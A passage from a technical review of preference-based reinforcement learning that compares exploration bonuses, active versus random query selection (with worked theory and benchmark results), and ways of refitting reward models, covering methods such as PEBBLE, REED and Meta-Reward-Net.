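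Liang and colleagues added the RUNE bonus to PEBBLE on six robot-arm tasks. With 500 labels, success rose from 80% to 100% on Door close and from 86% to 99% on Window close. On Door unlock with 2,500 labels, it rose from 64% to 80%, but the standard deviation between runs was over 40 points. Three other exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching new or unpredictable situations, also sped up learning, but less than RUNE did.

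Uncertainty about the reward can still lead the agent somewhere useless. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) plotted where a robot arm went while learning to lock a door. After 200,000 steps, the RUNE agent had not concentrated on the area around the lock. SENIOR's bonus is largest at positions that are common in the preference data but rare in the agent's recent experience, and it drew the arm towards the lock. SENIOR also picks pairs of clips that show plenty of movement in different directions, so that people can compare them easily. Across six robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE averaged 53% success, RUNE 60%, and PEBBLE with SENIOR's two changes 86%.

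In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans its exploration. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to predict the next 7 or 11 steps. A predicted future scores higher if it has more predicted reward or more uncertainty about the reward, how the environment works, or what happens after the plan ends. At every step, the planner tries 512 action sequences and refines the best 64 over six rounds, and the agent takes only the first action of the resulting plan. Once the labels run out, the agent switches to an ordinary learned policy.

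On ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 62.6% for the same planner without uncertainty. The gain was largest on hard tasks such as Drawer open, where success rose from 43.7% to 77.7%.

But when Nabail and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, uncertainty about the reward mattered least. Average success was still 75.5% without it, but fell to 69.8% without uncertainty about the environment. Most of the benefit of exploring may have come from learning how doors and drawers move, rather than from finding better clips for people to label.

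UBP2's selection rule also mattered, as average success fell to 69.3% without it. The rule scores each pair by adding the average predicted chance that the first clip wins to the standard deviation of the predictions. Oddly, a pair scores 0.99 if three models all predict 99%, but only 0.83 if they predict 90%, 10% and 50%, although the second pair's label would be far more informative. The rule may help because a pair with a clear winner is likely to include a good clip. It searches the whole replay buffer, as in the compromise that hurt QPA, but Nabail and colleagues did not compare UBP2 with QPA.

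They also prove that UBP2's total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average regret per run shrinks towards zero. The proof relies on well-calibrated Gaussian processes, while the program uses ensembles of neural networks, and they do not spell out how errors in learning from comparisons add to the regret. When the agent had to learn Cheetah run from camera images, simpler methods without a planner did better than UBP2. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove regret guarantees for a method that avoids much of the computation of such optimistic planning. It explores by adding randomness and uses experimental design to choose a batch of comparisons.

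### Which tasks suit which approach

Following the agent works best when it can reach good behaviour through a series of small improvements. A simulated walker that stumbles can learn to stumble less, then to walk, and at each stage people can see in its recent clips what to encourage. QPA has its clearest results on tasks like this. It still depends on exploration. Its underlying algorithm rewards the agent for acting somewhat randomly, and performance suffered when Hu and colleagues removed that reward. They favour exploring with actions but think that exploring with queries wastes labels.

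That distinction removes much of the apparent conflict. RUNE, SENIOR and PB² are mainly ways to find new behaviour, and clips of new behaviour are also recent. A program could combine an exploration bonus with a small buffer of recent runs. The evidence against broad querying is strongest for old clips of an agent that has since improved.

Exploration matters more when small changes to the current behaviour don't help. For example, a robot arm that never touches a window produces only clips in which the window stays shut. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, QPA and PEBBLE both averaged 53% on the robot-arm tasks. QPA did better than PEBBLE on Door lock (90% against 82%) but much worse on Window close (26% against 60%). More varied clips also help when the labeller can't reliably choose between near-identical ones, a difficulty that doesn't show up in experiments with a perfect scripted labeller.

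Following the agent is also a poor choice if the reward model will be reused. Lindner and colleagues warn that even IDRL, which considers several policies, may not produce a reward model that generalises well to other environments, because it learns only what it needs to find a good policy in one environment. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen Atari reward models had a similar weakness and failed with some new agents. Labels about routes the first agent would never take may be useful for the next agent even if they don't help the first.

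## Does choosing queries save labels compared with picking them at random?

In theory, choosing queries can save a great many labels. In experiments with trained agents, the savings have mostly been modest, and random querying has done better on some tasks.

The theoretical advantage is easiest to see when there is only one number to learn. Suppose a robot's reward is $w$ times its speed plus $1-w$ times its smoothness, where $w$ is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. If one clip is faster by $a$ and the other is smoother by $b$, a labeller who never makes mistakes will prefer the faster clip when $wa > (1-w)b$, which means

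$$w > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Each query therefore tests whether $w$ lies above or below a cut point, and a program that can find clips with any $a$ and $b$ can put the cut anywhere. Bisection puts it in the middle of the remaining range, so each answer halves that range. After $n$ answers the range has width $1/2^n$, so ten answers locate $w$ to within 1/1024.

Now suppose the program picks its cuts at random, and every value of $w$ is equally likely. The $n$ cuts and $w$ itself are $n+1$ random points, which divide the line from 0 to 1 into $n+2$ gaps. By symmetry, each gap has an average length of $1/(n+2)$. The range that is still possible consists of the two gaps on either side of $w$, so its expected width is

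$$\frac{2}{n+2}.$$

Setting this equal to 1/1024 gives $n = 2{,}046$. Random cuts need about 200 times as many labels because most of them land where the answer is already certain. After 100 random labels, the remaining range is about 0.02 wide, so only one new cut in 50 can narrow it.

Most programs in the training loop draw some random pairs and keep the best, rather than placing the cut freely. Christiano and colleagues drew ten pairs for every one they used. At that ratio, a program has drawn $10n$ cuts after $n$ labels. Even if people had labelled all of them, the expected range would be $2/(10n+2)$, so reaching 1/1024 takes at least 205 labels. A pool of this size limits the saving to about a factor of ten, however good the selection rule is.

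### Results with trained agents

Christiano and colleagues ran the first controlled test with deep networks. They compared choosing queries by disagreement among three reward networks with choosing them at random, and kept the rest of the algorithm, including the three networks, the same. Each version had 700 scripted labels and five runs on the robot tasks, and about 5,500 labels and three runs on the Atari games. Choosing queries by disagreement had no consistent benefit and made performance worse on some tasks. Their paper plots a learning curve for each task but gives no average effect. They also tested a single network with random queries, but this changes both the reward the agent trains on and how queries are chosen, so it can't isolate the effect of selection.

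Ibarz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on Atari a year later. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement did not improve on random querying and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it. They give this as a reason for their design but don't report the scores behind it.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) compared random querying with two selection rules, ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy, using a scripted labeller and ten runs of each version. Both rules beat random querying on Quadruped, in which a four-legged robot has to walk, but neither did better than random on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks.

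One possible reason is that the simpler tasks left little room for improvement. The main locomotion experiments used 400 to 1,400 labels, and with 1,400 the agents matched ones trained on the true reward. If random querying also gets close to that level, a better rule for choosing queries can't raise performance much further.

In *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks with several kinds of scripted labeller, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared six ways of picking queries. They again used Quadruped and ten runs, with total budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels. Three of the rules were random querying, disagreement and entropy. A fourth, "coverage", spreads the queries out so that every candidate pair is close to a labelled one. The other two first pick uncertain pairs and then choose a spread-out set from among them.

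Choosing queries by disagreement or entropy worked best. Coverage did no better than random querying and took longer to compute, and adding it to either uncertainty rule did not help. This is surprising, because a varied batch should contain fewer duplicates. Coverage may have failed to help because the program measured variety by comparing the robot's raw state at each step, which can make two similar strides look very different if they start at different moments.

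In the same experiment, agents trained with the disagreement and entropy rules earned higher returns than those trained with the other rules, even though these two rules produced more ties. This result addresses a common objection that uncertainty rules waste labels on equally good clips. The scripted labeller could call a tie, which is informative because it indicates that the two clips' total rewards are close. A person who had to pick a winner at random would provide less information.

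Both papers found a benefit on the same task with the same training algorithm, and they share three authors. Together they are good evidence that selection helps on Quadruped, but they don't show how many other tasks it helps on.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer controlled comparisons also give mixed results. *LEMUR* (2026) trains agents to serve several labellers whose preferences conflict. One of its experiments held the number of labels and clip length fixed and compared random querying with picking the highest-entropy pairs from a pool ten times as large. Picking by entropy gave a modest gain, but random querying achieved most of the possible return without the extra computation. How much behaviour each query covered mattered much more than which clips it showed.

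Zhou and Biyik tested their method, PreferenceEKF, and its competitors with both random and selected queries, running each version 12 times on each set of recorded behaviour. With queries chosen by disagreement, PreferenceEKF matched or outperformed the other methods on most tasks. But it did very badly on a large maze and on recordings of a robot hand twirling a pen, and these two failures made selection look worse than random querying on average. The experiment measured how well the reward models predicted new labels, so it leaves out the effects of a changing agent.

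The results for UBP2 and IDRL in the previous section fit the same uneven pattern. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selected and random queries for language models at matched budgets.

### Why the savings are smaller than in the ideal case

Bisection relies on perfect answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers are least reliable when two clips are about equally good, and those are the clips that bisection picks. Suppose the difference between the clips' total rewards is $10(w-c)$, where $c$ is the cut point. The Fisher information about $w$ from one label is then

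$$100\,p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the labeller prefers the faster clip. This reaches its maximum of 25 when the cut is exactly at $w$. If $w$ is 0.5, a random cut provides 9.9 on average. Estimating $w$ with a standard error of 1/1024 would take about 42,000 labels with the best possible cuts and 106,000 with random ones. Noise has reduced the saving from a factor of 200 to a factor of 2.5.

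The saving depends on how decisive the labeller is. If we replace the 10 with 1,000, almost every answer is certain and the best cuts are 250 times as informative as random ones. Noise can't be the main reason for the weak results of Christiano and colleagues, whose scripted labeller never made mistakes. It may still play a part, because their reward model learned from the labels as if some were wrong. This meant a single answer could not rule out half of the possibilities, whereas in bisection it does.

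Large batches are another problem. Bisection needs each answer before it can choose the next query, but in the *B-Pref* runs the scripted labeller answered 100 or 200 queries per feedback session. The table shows the expected range for $w$ after ten perfect answers:

| How the program chooses ten cuts | Expected range |
|---|---|
| One at a time, always in the middle | 0.001 |
| Two batches of five, evenly spaced | 0.028 |
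| One batch of ten, evenly spaced | 0.091 |
| At random | 0.167 |
| One batch of the ten top-scoring cuts | about 0.5 |

The last row is worse than random because the top-scoring cuts are all close to the middle and so test nearly the same thing, while a random batch already has some variety. This may be one way a sensible selection rule can do worse than random querying.

Choosing queries also takes longer to pay off when the reward has many unknown weights. Suppose there are 100 weights, each known only to lie in a range 1 wide, and each query tests one of them. After one label per weight, bisection leaves each range 0.5 wide and random cuts leave it 0.67 wide. After ten labels per weight, the widths are 0.001 and 0.17. Selection becomes much more valuable once the reward model can predict the answers to most random queries. A deep reward model has thousands of weights, and although they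 don't all have to be learned separately, a few hundred labels may be too few to reach that point. This fits Akrour and colleagues' artificial test, in which selection lost its advantage in high dimensions.

Bisection also tracks exactly which values of $w$ remain possible, while an ensemble of three networks indicates them only roughly. If the networks' estimates of $w$ were drawn independently at random from the remaining range, all three would fall on the same side of the middle a quarter of the time. The networks would then predict the same answer to the most informative query, and ensemble disagreement would give that query a low score. Real networks learn from the same labels, so their estimates are probably more alike than independent draws.

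Random sampling beat active selection in *RENEW* (2026), which uses comparisons to train a model of how an environment responds to actions, not a reward model. The test used two small control tasks, with 100,000 labels and 1,562 training steps, and averaged results over ten runs. The selection method was based on disagreement among three networks. The paper explains that random samples already cover such small tasks well, and that disagreement is a noisy measure of error when the environment's states vary continuously. Poor uncertainty estimates may therefore have cancelled out the benefit of selection. The paper argues that selection is more useful with fewer training steps.

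The agent's behaviour also changes during training, whereas $w$ stays fixed throughout bisection. A label can be very informative about behaviour the agent no longer shows, a problem Hu and colleagues call query-policy misalignment. Having a good pool of clips can therefore matter more than having a good rule for choosing among them.

Some methods get closer to the ideal by creating the queries they need. *CRED* (2026) designs the situations in which a robot acts, so it isn't limited to the available clips. In a user study, the reward was a weighted sum of known features. On a tabletop task, the rewards learned with CRED had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended reward, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. Theory would predict large savings in this setting, because there are few unknowns and the program has a lot of control over its queries.

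### What theory guarantees

Most guarantees about the number of queries assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the reward model is then a logistic regression on the differences between the clips' features, as Liu and colleagues point out.

Under these assumptions, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after a number of queries that grows as

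$$\frac{\kappa d^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa$ measures how uninformative the most lopsided comparison could be. If the difference between two total rewards can reach 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, and if it can reach 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. An earlier bound for a similar method grows with $\kappa^2$, so this is a large improvement.

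The formula is more useful for showing how the number of queries grows than for predicting it. With ten features, a $\kappa$ of 150 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, it gives 15 million queries, while experiments often use a few hundred or a few thousand labels. Halving $\varepsilon$ to make the target more precise quadruples the number of queries, while bisection needs only one more answer to halve its range.

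The basic algorithm doesn't choose its queries, and people label a pair of runs in every round. A second version collects many pairs before anyone labels them. It uses the determinant from D-optimal design to calculate how much information labelling every pair once would give. It then picks the most informative pairs, sometimes repeating one, until it has collected that much information.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the second version has the same regret guarantee as the first, apart from a constant factor. This shows that selection does little harm, but not that it saves labels. They cite a result by Sekhari and colleagues (2023) that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of rounds if total regret is to grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so no selection rule can guarantee large savings on every problem.

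Choosing queries can still help on easier tasks. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the basic algorithm and two versions of the batched one, with and without the selection step, on a task in which a cart balances a pole, using ten runs and simulated labels. All three performed about as well as training on the true reward, but the batched version with selection needed substantially fewer queries. The two batched versions differ only in the selection step, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of selection, although only on one simple task.

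### When random querying provably fails

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger theoretical argument for choosing queries. It constructs a problem that random querying almost always gets wrong. The paper is about language models, but the same mathematics applies to a robot.

Suppose a robot can face 10,000 situations, each with two possible actions, and people can label 100 comparisons. In 9,999 of the situations, the better action is faster by 1 and equally safe. In the last one, perhaps an icy slope, the better action is slower by 0.5 but safer by 0.87. The true reward is

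$$\alpha\,(0.5 \times \text{speed} + 0.87 \times \text{safety}),$$

so the better action is ahead by $\alpha/2$ in every situation. The proof sets $\alpha/2$ to 9.2, which makes the labels almost perfectly reliable.

A set of 100 random queries has a 99% chance of missing the icy slope. All the labels then favour the faster action, and the best-fitting reward model of the allowed size puts all its weight on speed. On the icy slope, the robot picks the wrong action and loses 9.2 points. Allowing for the small chance of a labelling mistake, this happens at least 98% of the time. More random labels don't help much until there are nearly as many labels as situations.

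A rule that selects queries with unexplored combinations of features would do much better. After one label about an ordinary situation, it would select a query about the icy slope. If both answers were correct, the best-fitting weights would be exactly right after two labels.

The result depends on how we measure failure. Das and colleagues use the loss in the worst situation, which is 9.2. If the robot met all the situations equally often, its average loss would be 0.0009. The worst case is the right measure if a mistake on the slope would destroy the robot, but if a mistake would only delay it, random querying does almost no harm. The example supports choosing queries when rare situations matter and common ones provide no information about them.

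Das and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss of their own method shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of labels, again leaving out logarithms. Four times as many labels should therefore halve the loss. But the bound also contains $\sqrt{\kappa}$, and $\kappa$ is about 100 million in the icy-slope example. With 100 labels, the bound is well over 1,000 even without its constants, so it is uninformative for a loss that can't exceed 9.2. The case for selection in this example rests on working through it directly rather than on the general guarantee.

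The method also assumes that the program can ask about any situation. This is reasonable for a list of prompts, but an agent in a game has to reach a situation before anyone can label it. If a robot never goes near an icy slope, no way of choosing among its clips will get the slope labelled.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

A fair comparison of chosen and random queries must at least use the same number of labels for both and draw the queries from the same kind of pool. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) calls this the minimum control in its plan for testing disagreement-based selection on language models. Such selection can also succeed for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, since prompts that cause disagreement may be harder or lead to longer answers. The plan therefore adds stricter control groups that match the selected examples on such properties but ignore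 disagreement. The pilot results cover only the random control.

If a rule that selects clips by uncertainty tends to pick ones with a lot of movement, its labels may be more useful because people can see what is happening. A control could pick at random from clips with equally large movements. If it did just as well, researchers could leave out the uncertainty estimates.

In a training loop, the version that chooses queries and the version that picks them at random also need the same exploration method, number of reward networks, labelling schedule and amount of reward-model refitting. Ni and colleagues report that their SENIOR method is at least four times as feedback-efficient as its competitors. On Door Lock, one version of SENIOR reached nearly 100% success with 250 labels, while other methods needed 1,000 or more. But SENIOR changes how the agent explores as well as how it picks queries,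 so this comparison can't show how much of the saving comes from selection.

The pools can't contain identical clips for long, because different labels lead to different reward models and therefore different behaviour. This divergence is part of the effect that researchers want to measure, so they should build the pools the same way but let the contents differ.

Few of the published experiments have enough runs to detect a modest saving. Suppose returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20%, and choosing queries improves them by 10%. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 13%, which is larger than the effect. Researchers would need about 63 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A result of "no gain" from three or five runs is therefore compatible with a useful improvement, and an apparent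 gain on one task may be due to chance.

A difference in performance at one label budget doesn't show how many labels selection saves. Suppose agents reach 80% success with 500 chosen queries and 75% with 500 random ones. If reaching 80% takes 550 random queries, selection saves 9% of the labels, and if it takes 1,000, selection saves half. Researchers have to test several budgets to find out.

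## How should the reward model be refitted, and how does the agent keep up?

However the queries are chosen, each batch of answers requires refitting the reward model to the new labels and retraining the agent, which learned from the old model's scores. How the reward model is refitted affects how hard it is to retrain the agent.

### Old weights, old labels

Refitting can start from the reward model's current weights or from new random ones. Most programs start from the current weights. In PEBBLE, for example, Lee and colleagues initialise three reward networks once, then train them further after each feedback session on all the labels collected so far.

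Retraining the reward model from scratch would avoid carrying over early mistakes. It would also avoid loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes slower to fit new data after long training. But the agent might then have to adjust to changes that no labeller asked for. Labels determine the reward only for behaviour similar to the labelled clips, and elsewhere the model's output depends partly on its random starting weights. A new network could therefore fit the labels equally well but score other behaviour very differently. Since these reward models are small, a program could occasionally train a new network on the same labels and switch only if it predicted held-out answers clearly better.

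A program that refits the reward model from its old weights should also keep training it on the old labels. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on tasks such as closing a drawer, then collected 20 to 400 scripted labels for an extra preference about style, such as closing it from the right. Refitting on the new labels alone caused what the paper calls "catastrophic reward forgetting". The refitted drawer model gave high scores to only a narrow range of behaviour, so a robot trained with it might push the table from the right and leave the drawer open.

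Training on old and new labels together gave a higher return on the original task than training on new labels alone in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered six simulated tasks with five runs each. On Button Press with 200 new labels, the return was 1,035 with the old labels and 210 without them. Dropping the old labels also lowered the style return, which measures the new preference, in 8 of the 12 comparisons.

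FLoRA itself needs no old labels. It freezes each layer's old weights $W$ and learns a small correction, so that the layer uses

$$W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a 256 × 256 matrix, it has 65,536 entries, whereas a $B$ with 16 columns and an $A$ with 16 rows have only 8,192 in total. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the old one. Compared with training on all the labels, FLoRA preserved more of the original performance in 11 of the 12 comparisons but learned the new style less well in 7. A real four-legged robot that had to follow a person succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with FLoRA, and in 2 with refitting on the new labels alone.

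Forgetting is probably milder in an ordinary training loop, where the task stays the same and new labels rarely contradict old ones. But the reward model could still stop giving low scores to bad behaviour from early in training, and the agent could then drift back to it.

The starting weights can also come from other tasks. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) used meta-learning to find starting weights that can adapt to a new task from a few labels. This reduced the feedback needed during training 20-fold on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but it depends on having related tasks with their own labels.

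Keeping every label also lets old labels outweigh new ones, which is why Christiano and colleagues limited the Atari reward model to the most recent 3,000. Near the end of a run, 100 new labels make up 3.3% of 3,000 but only 1.8% of the full 5,500. Labelling slowed as training went on, so the 2,500 discarded labels came from the untrained agent and, at most, roughly the first sixth of training. With only a few hundred labels in total, there is much less reason to discard any.

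### How closely to fit the labels

In the 2017 Atari runs, the reward network was trained on about one label for every ten steps the agent took, or five million over a whole run, counting repeats. There were only 5,500 different labels, so each was used about 900 times on average. A network trained this often on the same labels can memorise them, including the mistaken ones, and then score new clips badly.

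To detect this, Christiano and colleagues held back $1/e$, or about 37%, of the labels from each network as a validation set. A random resample with replacement leaves out about that share anyway, so the validation set may not have reduced the training data any further. They also added an $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large weights, and adjusted its strength to keep the validation loss 10% to 50% above the training loss.

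If the training loss is 0.40, the validation loss should therefore be between 0.44 and 0.60. If the validation loss is 0.70, the network is memorising and the penalty should rise. If it is 0.41, the penalty is probably preventing the network from learning all it could, and should fall. The ratio doesn't measure how good the model is, because a network that predicts 50% for every pair has a loss of 0.69 on both sets, and so a ratio of 1.

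### The scale of the output

Refitting can shift or stretch the rewards even if people's preferences haven't changed, because the labels don't determine the offset and barely constrain the scale. Christiano and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games.

The reward's standard deviation matters because the learning algorithm weighs the reward against other terms, which for most of these agents included an entropy bonus for less predictable behavior, with a coefficient of 0.01. Relative to the reward, this bonus counts for 20 times as much when the standard deviation is 0.05 as when it is 1. The smaller value let the Atari agents keep the settings that other researchers had tuned for the games' real rewards.

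PEBBLE instead passes each network's output through the tanh function, which squeezes it to between −1 and 1, so a refit can't change the reward for a step by more than 2. But this makes high scores hard to tell apart. Raw outputs of 3 and 4 become 0.995 and 0.999, so if two 50-step clips have those outputs at every step, their totals differ by only 0.2, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the better clip a 55% chance of being preferred. The network can distinguish good behaviour from excellent only if its raw outputs stay small.

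### Why a changing reward misleads the agent

An off-policy agent usually learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. For each stored step, training moves the estimate towards a target:

$$r + \gamma V(s').$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the situation that followed, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

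Suppose the old reward model gave a stored step 0.8 and the refitted model gives it −0.2. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the next situation has a value of 5, the target should be 4.75. But if the replay buffer still holds the old score, the target is 5.75, and each time the agent trains on this step, it learns to overvalue the action. The error is 1 for a single step, but if the agent repeats a behaviour indefinitely and every step of it has the same outdated score, the error in its value grows to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

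After the stored score is corrected, $V$ still reflects old rewards for a while. PEBBLE's learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), computes $V$ with a slowly changing copy of the Q-function. Each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current version, so closing half the gap takes about 140 updates. The effect of the new rewards also has to spread backwards from each step to the ones before it.

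Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods because these avoid outdated scores by discarding experience after using it. But a policy that has settled on one way of acting may take some other action only once in 1,000 tries, so it would still be slow to discover that a changed reward favours that action. They therefore raised the entropy bonus for the robots to encourage more varied actions, and this was the only setting of the learning algorithms that they adjusted.

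### PEBBLE

On-policy learning is wasteful because most of what it discards is still valid. A stored step records a situation, an action and what happened next, and a refit of the reward model changes none of these. Only the score is out of date. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the experience and rescore the whole replay buffer after every refit:

```
reward model  <- 3 untrained networks
labels        <- none
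policy, replay buffer <- result of exploring without a task

repeat until the agent has used up its allowance of experience:

    # every K steps, while the annotation budget lasts
    pick M pairs of clips from the replay buffer
    send them to the labeller and add the answers to labels
    train the reward model further on all labels
    rescore every step in the replay buffer

    # at every step
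    take an action, score it with the reward model, store the step
    draw a random batch of stored steps
    update the Q-function, then the policy
```

Rescoring requires no new experience or labels, only one calculation per stored step with a small network.

The exploration at the start addresses a different problem. An untrained agent twitches at random, and people can learn little from comparing two clips of twitching. PEBBLE's agent first spends 10,000 steps seeking out unfamiliar situations. Its reward for reaching situation $s$ is

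$$\log \lVert s - s_k \rVert,$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th closest situation in the replay buffer. If that neighbour is 2 units away, the reward is 0.69, and if it is 0.1 away, the reward is −2.3, so the agent gains by moving away from where it has already been. The program also divides this reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. By the first feedback session, the clips show more varied and coherent movement. The explored steps stay in the buffer, and once the reward model has scored them the agent can learn the actual task from them.

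In Lee and colleagues' tests on three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. They compared it with Preference PPO, a version of the 2017 algorithm with a newer on-policy learner, which did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 labels. The two methods differ in several ways, however, including how they select queries. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to Preference PPO improved it on two of the three tasks, so part of PEBBLE's lead does not come from reusing experience.

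In a test on Quadruped with 1,400 labels, rescoring the buffer by itself improved performance significantly. Adding the exploration phase then improved both learning speed and the final result. This is good evidence that an off-policy agent needs up-to-date scores, though the test covers only one task and has no on-policy version for comparison.

On six robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE also matched an agent trained on the true reward, but with far more labels. The budgets went up to 10,000 labels on four of the tasks and 50,000 on the other two. At four seconds per answer, a person would take about 56 hours to provide 50,000 labels.

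Training with human labels took far fewer queries. Lee and colleagues taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip with 50, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 queries for Hopper's backflip. In both cases the researchers did the labelling themselves, so the comparison is only rough. Lee and colleagues also used 200 queries to correct a flaw in a hand-written reward, which had given a two-legged robot the maximum score for walking on one leg. After training on human labels, the robot used both legs.

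PEBBLE's reward model stops changing well before training ends. On two of the locomotion tasks, the scripted labeller answered 140 queries every 20,000 steps, so 1,400 labels lasted ten sessions, or about 200,000 steps. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) used a similar schedule for a walking robot and trained it for 500,000 steps, so the reward model was frozen for about 60% of training. Once the reward model is frozen, its scores no longer become outdated, but new labels can't correct any exploits the agent finds later.

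### Reward models that learn how the environment works

PEBBLE reuses old experience to train the agent, but its reward model learns only from labelled clips. Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps, or 1% of a run of 500,000. The other steps are unlabelled, but they record what each action leads to. This is useful because people usually judge outcomes, and two different actions with the same outcome should get similar rewards.

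Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train the reward model on all the steps with a second task, predicting what happens next. Their method, REED, works as follows:

1. One part of the network turns the situation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the action.
2. A shared part combines the two lists into a description of the step.
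3. A single layer uses this description to predict the list of numbers for the next situation, and training reduces the error.
4. Another single layer turns the same description into a reward, which the program fits to the labels in the usual way.

The program trains the network on the prediction task before it selects each batch of queries. The network then has less to learn from the labels, because it already represents steps partly by their consequences.

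REED has two versions, distillation and contrastive. Distillation maximises the cosine similarity between the predicted list and the actual one, so a network can make perfect predictions without learning anything by turning every situation into the same list. This happened on the robot-arm tasks, where most situations look alike. The contrastive version discourages this by making the network pick the true next situation out of many candidates, because it can only guess if they all have the same list.

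Metcalf and colleagues compared the distillation and contrastive versions with PEBBLE, using a scripted labeller and ten runs each. They divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward and averaged this ratio over training, so the score reflects learning speed as well as the final result. With 50 labels on Walker walk, PEBBLE scored 0.21, the distillation version 0.66 and the contrastive version 0.62.

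They conclude that REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500 on three locomotion tasks. Their figures support this only in part. On Quadruped walk, REED with distillation scored 0.65 with 50 labels, above PEBBLE's 0.56 with 500. On Walker walk, the best REED score with 50 labels was 0.66, below PEBBLE's 0.74 with 500, and on Cheetah run it was 0.70, below PEBBLE's 0.86. When agents learned from camera images, REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on all three tasks, but on Cheetah run both scored below 0.1.

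Two checks suggest that REED's benefit comes from the prediction task. REED needs a slightly different network, and using that network without the prediction task brought no benefit. A different extra task, which taught the network to recognise altered versions of the same image, hardly helped with only 50 labels.

REED also makes learning easier for the agent. Metcalf and colleagues found that, with few labels, the reward for each stored step varied less from one refit to the next under REED than under PEBBLE. With 500 or more labels, there was little difference. They then froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them, a test that Ibarz and colleagues' Atari models had failed in some games. New agents did better with REED's models than with PEBBLE's, and on Quadruped walk with more than 200 labels they also did better than the agents that had trained alongside the model. These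 locomotion tasks offer fewer loopholes than a game like Montezuma's Revenge, so the result is encouraging but does not directly show that REED would prevent the Atari failures.

### Fitting the reward by its effect on the agent

A reward model can predict the labels well and still be a poor teacher, for example if its errors happen to mislead the agent's value estimates. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, therefore also judge the reward by what the agent learns from it. Their idea is that a well-taught Q-function should itself be able to predict the labels. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are its values for the first steps of two clips, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first clip is

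$$\frac{e^{Q_1}}{e^{Q_1} + e^{Q_2}}.$$

The program adjusts the reward model in three steps. It first makes a copy of the Q-function and trains the copy for one step on the current rewards. It then measures how badly the copy predicts the stored labels. Finally, it works backwards to find how a change in the rewards would have improved the copy's predictions. The chain rule gives the gradient for the reward model's weights $\psi$ from one stored step as

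$$h\,\nabla_\psi r, \qquad h = 2\alpha\,(\nabla L)^{\top}\nabla Q,$$

where $L$ is the copy's loss on the labels, $\nabla L$ and $\nabla Q$ are gradients with respect to the Q-function's weights, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The number $h$ is negative if raising the step's value would improve the predictions. Gradient descent then raises the reward for that step, and lowers it if $h$ is positive.

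The program also fits the reward model directly to the labels, and Liu and colleagues argue that both kinds of training are necessary. The real Q-function then learns from the adjusted rewards, which the program recalculates for each batch it draws, so it never uses outdated scores.

A Q-value differs from a judgement of a clip, though, because it estimates what the current policy would earn from that point onwards, while the clip shows what an earlier policy did for a second or two. If an old clip shows a robot starting well and then falling, people will rightly mark it down. The current policy may no longer fall, in which case a high Q-value for the first step is correct, but the method treats it as an error. Metcalf and colleagues raise a related concern that the policy might bias the reward used to evaluate it, and they call for further investigation.

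In tests by Liu and colleagues with a scripted labeller and ten runs per task, Meta-Reward-Net outperformed PEBBLE on three locomotion and six robot-arm tasks, some with as few as 100 labels. When they raised the budget from 100 to 2,000 labels on Walker and Door Open, the two methods' results converged. Meta-Reward-Net's Q-function had a slightly lower mean squared error (0.10 against PEBBLE's 0.12 on Walker, and 0.48 against 0.52 on Door Open), but these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

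The advantage looks smaller in Metcalf and colleagues' experiments, which used the same ratio as before:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED (contrastive) | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Walker walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
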